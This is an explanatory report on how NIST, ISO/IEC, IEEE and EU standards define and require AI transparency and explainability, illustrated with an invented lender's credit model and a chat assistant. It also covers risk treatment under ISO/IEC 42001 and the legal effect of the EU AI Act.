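# Transparency and Explainability Requirements in AI Risk Management Standards and Their Effect on System Design

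## The standards and what they mean by transparency and explainability

Transparency and explainability requirements in AI standards and frameworks call for organisations to disclose information about their AI systems and make the systems' behaviour understandable to the people concerned. Broadly, transparency concerns what information people receive, and explainability concerns whether they can understand the reasons for what a system does. The best-known provisions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); ISO and IEC, international organisations that publish AI standards jointly; IEEE, an association of engineers; and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

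*IEEE P7001* (2021), an article about a draft IEEE standard, cites a 2019 survey in which Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. According to the article, designers have to build transparency and explainability into a system, which can be hard with neural networks or with systems that keep learning in use.

What developers have to build depends on whose definition they follow. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) acknowledges in its introduction that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", with people discussing the same methods under the names explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency.

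Two invented systems help to distinguish the meanings. The first is a credit-scoring model that a consumer lender uses to score applicants on their finances and repayment history. The lender declines any application that scores under 600. The second is a general-purpose chat assistant, built on a large language model, that a software company offers to the public. People ask it for anything from recipes to help with a tax form, and it declines some requests under the company's usage policy.

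### The bodies and their documents

NIST is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In 2020 Congress directed it to produce a resource for managing AI risks, which led to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST intends the framework to be voluntary and to suit any sector and use. It expects organisations to apply the framework in varying degrees and sets no minimum they must meet.

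ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, work through committees in which national standards bodies take part. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, produces several kinds of document. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), is a management system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's policies and processes rather than for a product. An independent auditor can check whether an organisation meets them and issue a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the lender manages its AI in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that an applicant could understand a decision of the credit model. It also doesn't settle any legal question. A note in ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), states that a statement of fulfilled requirements gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

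ISO/IEC 12792 is also a full International Standard, but it is a catalogue of the items of information that an organisation might disclose, grouped by whether they concern the system's context, the system, the model or the dataset. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines the vocabulary for the family.

TS 6254, published in September 2025, is a technical specification, which ranks below an International Standard. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when their members have not reached the agreement that a full standard needs. TS 6254 provides guidance, describing methods for achieving explainability and advising when each is applicable.

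IEEE took a different approach with its transparency standard. According to *IEEE P7001*, standards generally either offer guidelines or set requirements, and the drafters chose requirements, graded for five stakeholder groups. (The P marks a draft; IEEE published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021.) The requirements cover a system, its documentation, and the processes used to design and test it, so a product can pass or fail. The draft applies to all autonomous systems, from care robots to pure software, and the article gives chatbots and loan recommendation systems as examples.

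CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Its members worked with SC 42 on ISO/IEC 12792 under the Vienna Agreement, which governs cooperation between ISO and CEN. Unlike the other documents, European standards can gain legal effect. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty.

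### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in each sentence of a standard shows how binding that sentence is. ISO and IEC both follow Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. IEEE uses "shall" and "should" in the same way. If a standard contained the sentence "The provider shall record the sources of the training data", a lender without such a record could not truthfully claim conformity. If the verb were "should", the lender could do something else and still conform.

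A "shall" binds only those who claim conformity with the standard or who are required to follow it by a contract or law. ISO and IEC also mark some parts of their documents as informative, which means that those parts contain no requirements. Every annex in TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792 is informative, including the one in 12792 with examples of transparency templates, so a company can conform without using the templates.

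The convention does not apply to NIST's framework, which often uses "should" in its everyday sense of advice, and no claim of conformity depends on it. The convention also helps little with TS 6254, whose scope covers methods that organisations "can" use. An organisation cannot fail to comply with a statement of what it can do, so when a supplier advertises a product as "compliant with TS 6254", it is sensible to ask which sentence the claim refers to.

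### The definitions side by side

NIST's definitions are in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition of transparency also appears, with its notes, in the March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254. IEEE's wording comes from the 2021 draft.

| Term | Source | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | NIST | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it |
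| Transparency | ISO/IEC 22989 | Communication of appropriate information about the system to relevant stakeholders |
| Transparency | *IEEE P7001* | Transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, in a form meaningful to the stakeholder |
| Explainability | NIST | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
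| Explainability | *IEEE P7001* | How far the system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts |
| Interpretability | NIST | The meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose |

The NIST and ISO/IEC definitions of transparency differ in what must happen to information and whom it is for. NIST requires that information be available to individuals who interact with a system, whether or not they know they are doing so. ISO and IEC require that it be communicated to stakeholders, defined as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or see themselves as affected. A page buried in a lender's website plausibly meets the NIST wording, but it is doubtful whether it meets the ISO/IEC wording. Someone who applies for a loan through a broker never interacts with the credit model, so, read literally, NIST's definition excludes that person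 and the ISO/IEC definition does not.

The standards also differ on what the information should cover. The notes in ISO/IEC 22989 list features, performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols as examples of appropriate information. A fact sheet on the credit model's accuracy and training data fits that list well, but it would fall short of IEEE's definition, which calls for information relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. Only IEEE's definition explicitly requires honesty, which the article interprets strictly as excluding false or deceptive information. NIST, ISO and IEC presumably do not mean to permit deception, but an assessor working from ISO/IEC 22989 would have to argue that deceptive information is not "appropriate".

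Both NIST and ISO/IEC recognise reasons to limit disclosure. ISO and IEC note that revealing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality, and NIST wants organisations to consider the resources that transparency measures require and the need to protect proprietary information. NIST also notes that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but that these faults are very hard to detect in an opaque one.

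NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. When a lender declines a loan, for example, the "what" is that the model scored the application at 571 and the lender turned it down. The "how" is the model's procedure for adding up points. The "why" is that the applicant's debts take up so much of her income that the lender expects her to have trouble repaying.

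NIST's scheme is easy to remember, but its terms overlap a little more than they seem to. NIST suggests remedying poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most engineers would call an explanation. ISO and IEC do too. They define explainability in terms of reasons, so their definition covers much of what NIST calls interpretability. The TS 6254 draft uses "interpretation" separately, for what a person arrives at by understanding a reason, whether or not anyone has explained it.

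NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other, whereas the IEEE draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. *IEEE P7001* defends this by arguing that there may be no universally accepted definition of any ethical value, so a self-contained standard needs a workable one of its own. That is reasonable for a single standard, but a company that follows both has to work with two meanings of the same word.

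The term "black box" causes similar confusion, but the TS 6254 draft helps by splitting it in two. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs. An opaque box is a system whose structure does not let people understand how it decides, even with full access. If the software company published every parameter of its chat assistant's model, the model would be open but still opaque, since, according to the draft, a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. The lender's points system could instead be simple enough for anyone to follow but kept private on the lender's servers, which would make it closed but not opaque.

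### Rationale, justification and explanation

The word "reasons" in TS 6254 covers two different things. The published edition of September 2025 keeps the March draft's definition of explainability word for word. The more specific terms that follow come from the draft and may have changed before publication, so anyone who copies them into a contract or test plan should check them against the published edition.

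In the ISO/IEC draft, a decision is the outcome a system picks from several possible ones. For the lender, the possible outcomes are approval and refusal. A decision can also be a sentence or an image, so the vocabulary also applies to the chat assistant's replies. A cause is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision, such as the value of an input, the absence of an input, an interaction between two inputs, or a missing step in the procedure.

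A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system actually based its decision, so giving a rationale means identifying causes of that decision. A justification is information sufficient to select that decision from the possible outcomes, and the draft makes no assumption about whether it influenced the system. An explanation expresses a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.

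A declined loan shows the difference. Suppose the lender's model starts every applicant at 640 points and adds or subtracts from there. It subtracts 55 points from one applicant because she spends half her income on existing debts, and another 14 because her credit history goes back only fourteen months. Her score is 571, below the cut-off of 600, and the lender declines. She has also been in her job for only four months. The model has no input for time in a job, but the lender's written policy allows staff to decline anyone who has been in a job for less than six months.

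The debt burden is part of the rationale because it lowered the applicant's score. It is also a justification, because it would have been enough for a refusal on its own, reducing her score from 640 to 585. Her short credit history is part of the rationale too, but without the debts she would have scored 626 and received the loan. Her four months in the job are only a justification, because they are enough for a refusal under the policy but played no part in this one.

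The lender could send her either of two letters. The first says her debts are too high for her income. The second says the lender may decline applicants with less than six months in their job, and that she has four. Both are explanations in the draft's sense, and everything in the second is true. But if she acts on the second letter by waiting three months and applying again, the model will still take off 55 points for her debts and the lender will decline her again. If she acts on the first and pays down her debts until the model takes off only 10 points for them, she will reach 616 and pass.

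The second letter lacks what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. The draft includes a related measure, behavioural accuracy, which is whether the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Someone who took the second letter as the lender's rule would wrongly predict approval for a heavily indebted applicant with seven months in a job.

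The draft's objectives for explainability include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a decision was taken for the right reasons. Both require a rationale, but a justification is still useful. It is enough for a manager who only wants to know whether policy permitted the refusal, and it may be all that some systems can provide. When a user asks the chat assistant why it recommended a particular tax form, for example, the assistant generates new text. That text may contain good grounds for choosing the form, which would make it a justification, but its fluency is not evidence of whether those grounds produced the recommendation.

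A buyer who wants the first letter has to write "rationale" in the contract, because a requirement for "an explanation as defined in TS 6254" lets the lender send the second.

### One product, several verdicts

Suppose the lender has a long technical file on the credit model, written for engineers, with the formula, the weight of each input and a description of the data. Applicants receive one line that tells them the result. The model is explainable by NIST's definition, because the file represents the mechanisms underlying its operation. NIST does suggest tailoring such descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill, so a strict reader would fault the lender for not doing so. The model is barely explainable, or not explainable at all, by IEEE's definition, because none of this information is accessible to a non-expert. Under TS 6254, explainability depends on the audience, so the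 model is explainable to the engineers but not to the applicants.

The conclusions reverse if the lender has no file but sends applicants the letter about time in the job. Under TS 6254, the lender can then argue that the decision is explainable to the applicant, who can understand a sufficient reason for it. The lender cannot argue this under NIST's definition, because the letter describes no mechanism. The letter also fails under IEEE's draft, which treats explainability as a kind of transparency and so requires information about the causes of the decision, whereas the letter suggests a cause that played no part in it.

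The chat assistant is in a similar position when it answers questions about itself. Users can understand its answers, which would help it meet IEEE's definition if someone could show that the answers are accurate. The answers do not represent the mechanism in NIST's sense. So when a supplier calls a product explainable, a buyer still needs to know which document's definition the supplier is using and to whom the product is explainable.

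### Where the documents stand in late 2026

AI RMF 1.0 is still the published version of NIST's framework, though in August 2026 NIST had a notice above the text that a revision was in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those changes affects the definitions of transparency, explainability or interpretability. NIST may change the definitions too, since it describes the framework as a living document, so it helps to give the version number when quoting them in a policy or contract.

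The US government has also renamed the technology in its official documents. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The policy applies across the executive branch as far as the law permits. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a passage under which the branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

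The US order to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) changes the vocabulary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now, and thought the difficulty lay in the terminology of companies' governance programmes. US officials can now use the term for a points system for loans, although researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

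American agencies currently use both "AI" and "super intelligence (SI)", sometimes on the same page. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its 2017 topic page on AI *Super intelligence*, but the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on "super intelligence (SI) incidents". Anyone searching American documents for the rules on a system now has to try both terms. Lenders will soon meet the new one, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout a framework for its examiners and lists credit decisions first among the activities covered.

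## Identifying what NIST and ISO ask of an organisation

Once an organisation has settled on its definitions, it needs to list what is expected of it, and two of the main sources are NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Nearly all the relevant provisions in both call for a process in which the organisation examines a risk, chooses a response and keeps a record. Hardly any call for a property of the model itself, so the common reading that they require explainable models is mostly wrong. A lender can therefore satisfy many of the provisions while using a model that nobody can follow. It can also fail them with a points system that anyone could work out on paper, if it skips the process.

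### Seven outcomes in NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks. Each function contains numbered outcomes, and the organisation decides how to achieve them. Seven of these outcomes directly concern transparency and explainability.

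| Outcome | What it describes, shortened |
|---|---|
| MAP 1.6 | The relevant people contribute to the system's requirements and understand them, and designers take social as well as technical effects into account |
| MAP 2.2 | Documents cover the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to support their decisions |
| MAP 3.4 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators and practitioners become proficient with the system |
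| MAP 3.5 | The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight |
| MEASURE 2.8 | The organisation examines and documents risks associated with transparency and accountability |
| MEASURE 2.9 | The organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context, to inform responsible use and governance |
| MEASURE 3.3 | End users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation builds this feedback into its evaluation metrics |

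Organisations may pick the Core outcomes that suit their needs and resources, and NIST does not present the Core as a checklist. The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, has a page of suggested actions for each outcome. These suggestions are even weaker, since NIST invites users to borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

The Playbook reprints the Core's outcomes with small changes, such as "informed decisions" instead of "decisions" in MAP 2.2. Anyone copying an outcome into a contract or audit plan should therefore use the Core's wording. NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework.

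### From outcomes to design work

The Core illustrates MAP 1.6 with a sample requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests writing trustworthiness into the requirements from the start, interviewing end users, and involving the groups that the system may affect. NIST warns that teams without complete written requirements may consider only computational ones. For the lender, this means deciding who needs to understand what before anyone picks a model. An engineer can't build from "The system shall be transparent", but can build, and a tester can check, "For each declined application, the system shall return the input that lost the applicant the most points and the value used for that input".

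MAP 2.2 concerns when people should not rely on the system. NIST suggests documenting settings outside the system's intended use, agreeing criteria for explainability with end users, and checking whether those users interpret the output correctly. Someone who has never borrowed may be unlike anyone in the credit model's training data. A note in the manual does little good if the software still returns a confident-looking score, so the lender needs a rule that detects such cases and sends them to a person. The chat assistant's training data may include tax rules that have since changed. Users are more likely to see a warning about this if it appears when the conversation turns to tax than if it is in the general terms of use.

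Two outcomes deal with staff. For MAP 3.4, NIST points out that experts who use a system, such as physicians, know their own field and will probably not need to know data science. It suggests making the output unambiguous for the decision that follows and matching the complexity of an explanation to the complexity of the problem. For MAP 3.5, it suggests describing the system's mechanisms in model documents so that overseers can judge its risks. A loan officer who may overrule the credit model therefore needs a screen that shows the deductions behind a score, since the officer will probably not read a long file while a customer waits. The committee that oversees the model needs its formula and known weaknesses.

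The actions under MEASURE 2.8 mostly affect what the software records. NIST's *Measure* suggests keeping audit logs, testing explanations with different audiences (including the people the system makes decisions about), and maintaining statistics on overrides, complaints and response times. An organisation can't reconstruct most of this later. If a lender's override button doesn't store a reason, the lender will know how often loan officers disagreed with the model but not why. NIST also treats the chance to seek redress as a separate control, and notes that it usually depends on lower-level explainability work.

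MEASURE 2.9 comes closest to the model itself. Here NIST suggests verifying that developers build systems to produce "explainable models, post-hoc explanations and audit logs". It also suggests using inherently explainable approaches "when possible or available", and its examples include decision trees, rule-based models and generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. Other suggestions apply to any model:

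- document the model's type, input features, training data and decision thresholds;
- test explanations for fidelity (what section 1 called faithfulness), consistency and resistance to manipulation;
- ask users and affected people before release whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable.

On the same page, NIST asks organisations to state in writing what level of explainability the AI requires, given its purpose. NIST supplies no scale or minimum, so the lender has to defend its own answer.

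For MEASURE 3.3, NIST suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeals, and measuring how many people know they can give feedback. The last measurement matters because a low number of appeals might mean either that the model makes few mistakes or that declined applicants do not know they can object. A decline letter that explains how to appeal and gives a case number linked to the log would make the figures easier to interpret.

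### What the Generative AI Profile adds

In July 2024 NIST published a companion for generative systems, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). It lists suggested actions for five of the seven outcomes, but none for MAP 1.6 or MAP 3.5. The software company behind the chat assistant would use it alongside the Playbook.

Many of the profile's actions on transparency concern content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and who changed it, rather than explainability. Under MAP 3.4, for example, NIST suggests evaluating whether operators and users understand the origin of content, and training them in "digital content transparency". This helps someone find out whether a photograph is synthetic, but not why the assistant recommended one tax form over another.

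Other actions are more useful for that purpose. For MAP 2.2, NIST suggests documenting the system's upstream data sources and analysing how it interacts with external networks, so a company whose assistant searches the web should describe that connection. For MEASURE 2.8, it suggests testing the user instructions on users, and keeping the instructions the company gave to data annotators and to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults. The annotators' instructions are easy to overlook, but they can be some of the best evidence of what the company meant the assistant to do, because companies train assistants partly on human judgements of good and bad answers.

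For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests applying and documenting several kinds of explanation method. Developers can analyse embeddings, which are the model's numerical representations of words or other data. They can change a prompt and compare the outputs, remove terms from it, or use gradients to estimate which parts of the input most affected the result. They can also build a simpler surrogate that imitates the model. NIST links this action to the risk of confabulation, its term for false content that a system presents confidently, so the methods seem to be mainly diagnostic tools for developers. NIST does not say in this action that users should see the results.

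Under GOVERN 3.2, the profile also suggests defining criteria for the queries that an application should refuse. Under MEASURE 3.3, NIST suggests studying how users perceive generated content and how they may act on it. For the tax example, a company could check which form people file after reading the assistant's answer.

### Risk, impact and treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements on many of the same topics. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. The 2023 text is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, whose Slovenian edition is SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

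In the introduction to the final draft, ISO/IEC states that a lack of transparency or explainability "can warrant different safeguards" if it raises additional concerns compared with how people traditionally performed the task. For the lender, the comparison is with the loan officer who used to decide. She may have had poor reasons or been unable to explain them, but an applicant could ask her for them in person. If the model took that opportunity away, the lender has an additional concern to address.

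Clause 6.1 contains the core of the process. It requires an organisation to carry out a risk assessment, an impact assessment and risk treatment, according to a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own AI objectives and ranks risks by their consequences and likelihood. The impact assessment considers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society, and the organisation must take its results into account in the risk assessment. Without that step, an organisation could easily rank opacity too low, because a lender that wrongly declines an applicant loses only the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose a car she needs for work.

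ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000. It lists a lack of transparency and explainability as a source of risk. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 does the same, and also includes transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation might adopt. These lists are informative rather than mandatory, so they prompt a risk assessor to consider opacity but do not prohibit opaque models.

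Treating opacity as a source of risk also helps people write better entries in a risk register. "The model is a black box" is a poor entry because it doesn't identify a harm. A better entry is "A declined applicant cannot tell that the model used a wrong figure, so the error stands", which identifies who is harmed and suggests a remedy.

Risk treatment, in clause 6.1.3, is the step that changes the product. According to Cyberday's *AI risk treatment*, a guide from a compliance software company, the organisation selects ways to reduce its risks, determines the controls it needs and checks them against Annex A. Designated management then approves the plan and any risks that remain after treatment.

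Annex A is a catalogue of controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Several of the controls concern this subject:

- Technical documentation (A.6.2.7): the organisation determines which documentation each category of interested party needs, and provides it in a suitable form.
- Event logs (A.6.2.8): it determines at which stages of the life cycle to keep logs, and keeps them at least while the system is in use.
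- Information for users (A.8.2): it determines what users need to know and provides it.
- External reporting (A.8.3): it gives interested parties a way to report adverse impacts.
- Information for interested parties (A.8.5): it determines and documents its obligations to report information about the system.

These controls repeatedly use the verb "determine". They do not list facts that every applicant must receive or require a particular kind of model. But once the lender has determined that applicants need to know the main reason for a decline, an auditor can ask to see the letters to check that they state it.

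### Leaving a control out

Annex A is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, but not every control in it is compulsory. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* says that the organisation decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has not omitted a necessary one. If it needs a control that Annex A lacks, it adds the control and justifies that addition too.

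The organisation records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and excluded. The organisation can exclude a control because the risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no law, contract or other outside requirement calls for it. A careful organisation checks both, since a lender's risk assessment might show little need for a notice that its regulator requires.

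Suppose the lender bought its credit model from a supplier and does no development itself. It could reasonably exclude the control on documenting design and development, noting that the supplier does this work and that the contract gives the lender access to the records. It would then have to keep the controls on suppliers, because its justification for the exclusion depends on them.

Excluding event logs because storage is expensive would be much harder to defend. The lender found in its own risk assessment that staff need the logged figures to investigate a disputed decline, so the exclusion would contradict that finding. Cost can be a reason to log fewer fields or delete them sooner, but it doesn't remove the need for the control.

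Organisations have to consider the guidance in Annex B, but unlike with Annex A, they do not have to justify each part they leave out. Auditors sometimes forget this because Annex B is also normative and is much longer than Annex A.

### Do the standards require explainable models?

The table sets out what each text asks for and with what force.

| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.8 | An examined and documented risk | Voluntary outcome |
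| MEASURE 2.9 | A model that someone has explained, validated and documented | Voluntary outcome |
| Playbook on MEASURE 2.9 | Inherently explainable approaches, where possible or available | Suggestion |
| Generative AI Profile on MEASURE 2.9 | Documented results of explanation methods | Suggestion |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1 | Assessed risks and impacts, justified controls, management approval | Requirement for conformity |
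| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Documentation, logs and information | Requirement, unless the organisation justifies an exclusion |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Attention to opacity as a source of risk | Guidance |

The best evidence for the common reading is MEASURE 2.9 and its page in the Playbook. MEASURE 2.9 calls for the organisation to have explained the model, which does seem to require a model that it can explain. In a passage on trade-offs between characteristics, NIST also lists accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems among those it considers undesirable.

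There is stronger evidence that the NIST framework does not rule out unexplainable systems. A model is "explained" when people have done the work of explaining it, and the Playbook accepts post-hoc explanations as part of that work. Under MANAGE 3.2 in the Generative AI Profile, NIST recommends explanation techniques to mitigate risks from "unexplainable" systems, which would make little sense if the framework prohibited them. MEASURE 1.1 also provides for trustworthiness characteristics that an organisation will not or cannot measure, which the organisation should document properly.

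In MEASURE 2.8, NIST asks the organisation only to examine and document the risks, not to demonstrate that the system is explainable. Neighbouring outcomes do call for specific properties. In MEASURE 2.5, NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable. In MEASURE 2.6, it describes a system that its developers have demonstrated to be safe, that can fail safely, and whose residual risk stays within the organisation's tolerance.

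NIST also regards its guidance on explainability as unfinished. Its roadmap for the framework lists guidance on explainability and interpretability among its top priorities, citing a need to connect that field more directly to risk management. The same list includes guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances. Until both exist, assessors have no NIST-defined level of explainability against which to judge a model.

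The model's properties can still matter. Under MAP 1.6 an organisation writes its own requirements, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on system requirements and specification. If the lender specifies that the system shall return the input that counted most against the applicant for every declined application, a model that can't do so fails the lender's specification. The standard required only a process for setting requirements, and the lender used that process to require a property of the model. Most of the standards' influence on engineering comes through requirements that organisations set for themselves in this way. People who care about explainability should therefore take part in writing those requirements, because by the time of the audit it is usually too late to change the model.

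Neither document clearly prevents a determined company from examining the opacity of its system, recording that it is severe, having a manager accept the risk and carrying on as before. It is therefore fair to object that this approach rewards paperwork. The records make such conduct harder to hide, because they show who knew about the risk and who accepted it. Whether they change the decision depends on who reads them and on whether a law or a customer demands more.

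Requiring the model to have a property such as explainability would not settle the matter either. Anyone could already follow the lender's points system, yet an applicant who receives a one-line decline learns nothing from it.

### One risk in the credit model, under NIST

The applicant from section 1 scored 571, partly because the model took off 55 points for her debts. Suppose the debt figure was wrong because the data still included a loan she had repaid. With the right figure, the model would have taken off only 10 points, and she would have passed with 616. Her one-line letter mentioned neither the debts nor the figure, so she had no way to notice the error.

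The lender begins in the map function. It declines 20,000 applications a year. Staff recheck a random sample of 400 and find 12 with a wrong debt figure, including 5 applications that would have passed with the right one. That suggests about 600 wrong figures and 250 wrongly declined applicants a year. The lender also records that the true numbers could be quite different because the sample is small. In line with MAP 1.5, which covers risk tolerance, it decides to tolerate at most 60 such cases a year.

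For MEASURE 2.8, the lender documents the cause of the errors. The data supplier makes them, and the lender asks it to fix them, but they persist because nobody who knows the true figure ever sees the one the model used. Transparency can solve this part of the problem.

NIST lists four kinds of response under MANAGE 1.3: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk. The lender can't accept 250 cases under its own tolerance. Insurance would transfer the cost without helping the applicant, and giving up the model would avoid the risk but bring back slower decisions. The lender chooses to mitigate, and writes a new requirement under MAP 1.6 that every decline letter shall name the largest points deduction, print the figure behind it and explain how to dispute it.

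The printed figure is the important part because the applicant can check it. If the letter says that she spends half her income on debt payments, she can compare that with her bank statement. She might well believe a letter that said only that her debts were too high, but she would have no figure to check.

Under MEASURE 2.9, engineers recalculate a sample of scores to confirm that each letter gives the model's actual largest deduction. The lender then shows the letter to 40 volunteers, along with financial records that contradict it, and 32 find the error. If real applicants found errors at the same rate, appeals would correct about 200 of the 250 cases and leave 50, which is within the tolerance. Real applicants may do worse, since nobody has told them to look for a mistake. The lender therefore tracks appeals under MEASURE 3.3 and expects about 100 successful ones in the first six months.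 If only 20 arrive, it checks another sample to find out whether the data have improved or people are ignoring the letter.

The lender records the remaining 50 cases under MANAGE 1.4, which covers residual risks to a system's buyers and end users. Here the end users are the lender's own staff. Read literally, MANAGE 1.4 doesn't cover the applicants, who bear most of the harm, so the lender should name them in the record too.

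By the end, the lender has a file with the sample, the tolerance, the requirement, the recalculated scores, the volunteers' results and the appeal figures. The lender can show this file to a customer or a regulator, but no one can use it to certify that the lender has met the framework.

### The same risk under ISO/IEC 42001

The lender can reuse most of that file. NIST's crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs GOVERN 1.3, on deciding how much risk management a system needs, with clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3. The pairing shows where the subjects overlap, but work done for one document doesn't necessarily satisfy the other, and the lender has several things to add.

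The lender first needs an impact assessment. The 250 applicants have little effect on its profits, but some of them will have paid more for credit elsewhere or gone without. The lender documents these effects and ranks the risk higher because of them. It then adopts the same new letter as its treatment and compares the plan with Annex A.

The comparison shows that the system overwrites applicants' debt figures each month, although staff can only investigate a dispute if they can see the figure that the model used on the day. The lender therefore adds the control on event logs to the statement of applicability, with this risk as the justification, and engineers change the software to store the inputs with each decision. The lender also includes the control on external reporting, because applicants need a way to dispute a figure, and the control on information for users, because loan officers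 need to know how to handle the disputes. The applicants are not users of the system in the ordinary sense, so the lender covers their letter under technical documentation and information for interested parties.

A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the 50 remaining cases. The auditor will look for that approval, along with the risk assessment, the impact assessment, the statement of applicability and the stored inputs. A missing approval is a nonconformity for the lender, even if the letter works perfectly.

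The lender could instead have set its tolerance at 300 cases a year, kept the one-line letter, and obtained a manager's signature. The auditor could challenge that tolerance as inconsistent with the lender's own impact assessment and ask why the statement of applicability left out controls that the risk seemed to require. But no clause in ISO/IEC 42001 sets a maximum number of wrongly declined applicants.

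## Checking when a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the lender choose its own tolerance for wrong declines, but a law or a customer may not allow this. A law or contract can also give a voluntary standard legal effect. Under EU law, a company that follows a standard can be presumed to have met a legal duty. A US state can let a company cite its compliance with a standard as a defence, and a contract can require compliance.

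Contracts are the most direct way to turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty, and public bodies also use them this way when they buy systems. A supplier that promises to stay certified to ISO/IEC 42001 breaches the contract if the certificate lapses. A promise to "follow the NIST framework" is harder to enforce because the framework sets no minimum requirements, so it is better for the buyer to write its own testable requirements into the contract.

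### The presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, so the credit model is high-risk if the lender uses it in the EU. If staff had written every points rule by hand, the model might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. A general-purpose chat assistant is not high-risk merely because people ask it about tax.

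The EU AI Act describes what high-risk systems must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. In its 2025 request for these standards, the European Commission limited the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a cited standard, or part of one, covers. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so a buyer can look up what a claim of conformity covers.

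Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary. A provider can comply with the Act in another way, but it then has to demonstrate full compliance itself. A provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, though an authority can still show that the system does not comply.

### What Articles 13, 14, 50 and 86 require

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A lender that buys its credit model is therefore a deployer, while one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

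Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for *deployers* to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions for use that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect its logs. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 doesn't require any of this information to reach the applicant, so a supplier could comply by providing excellent instructions even if the lender still sent applicants one-line letters.

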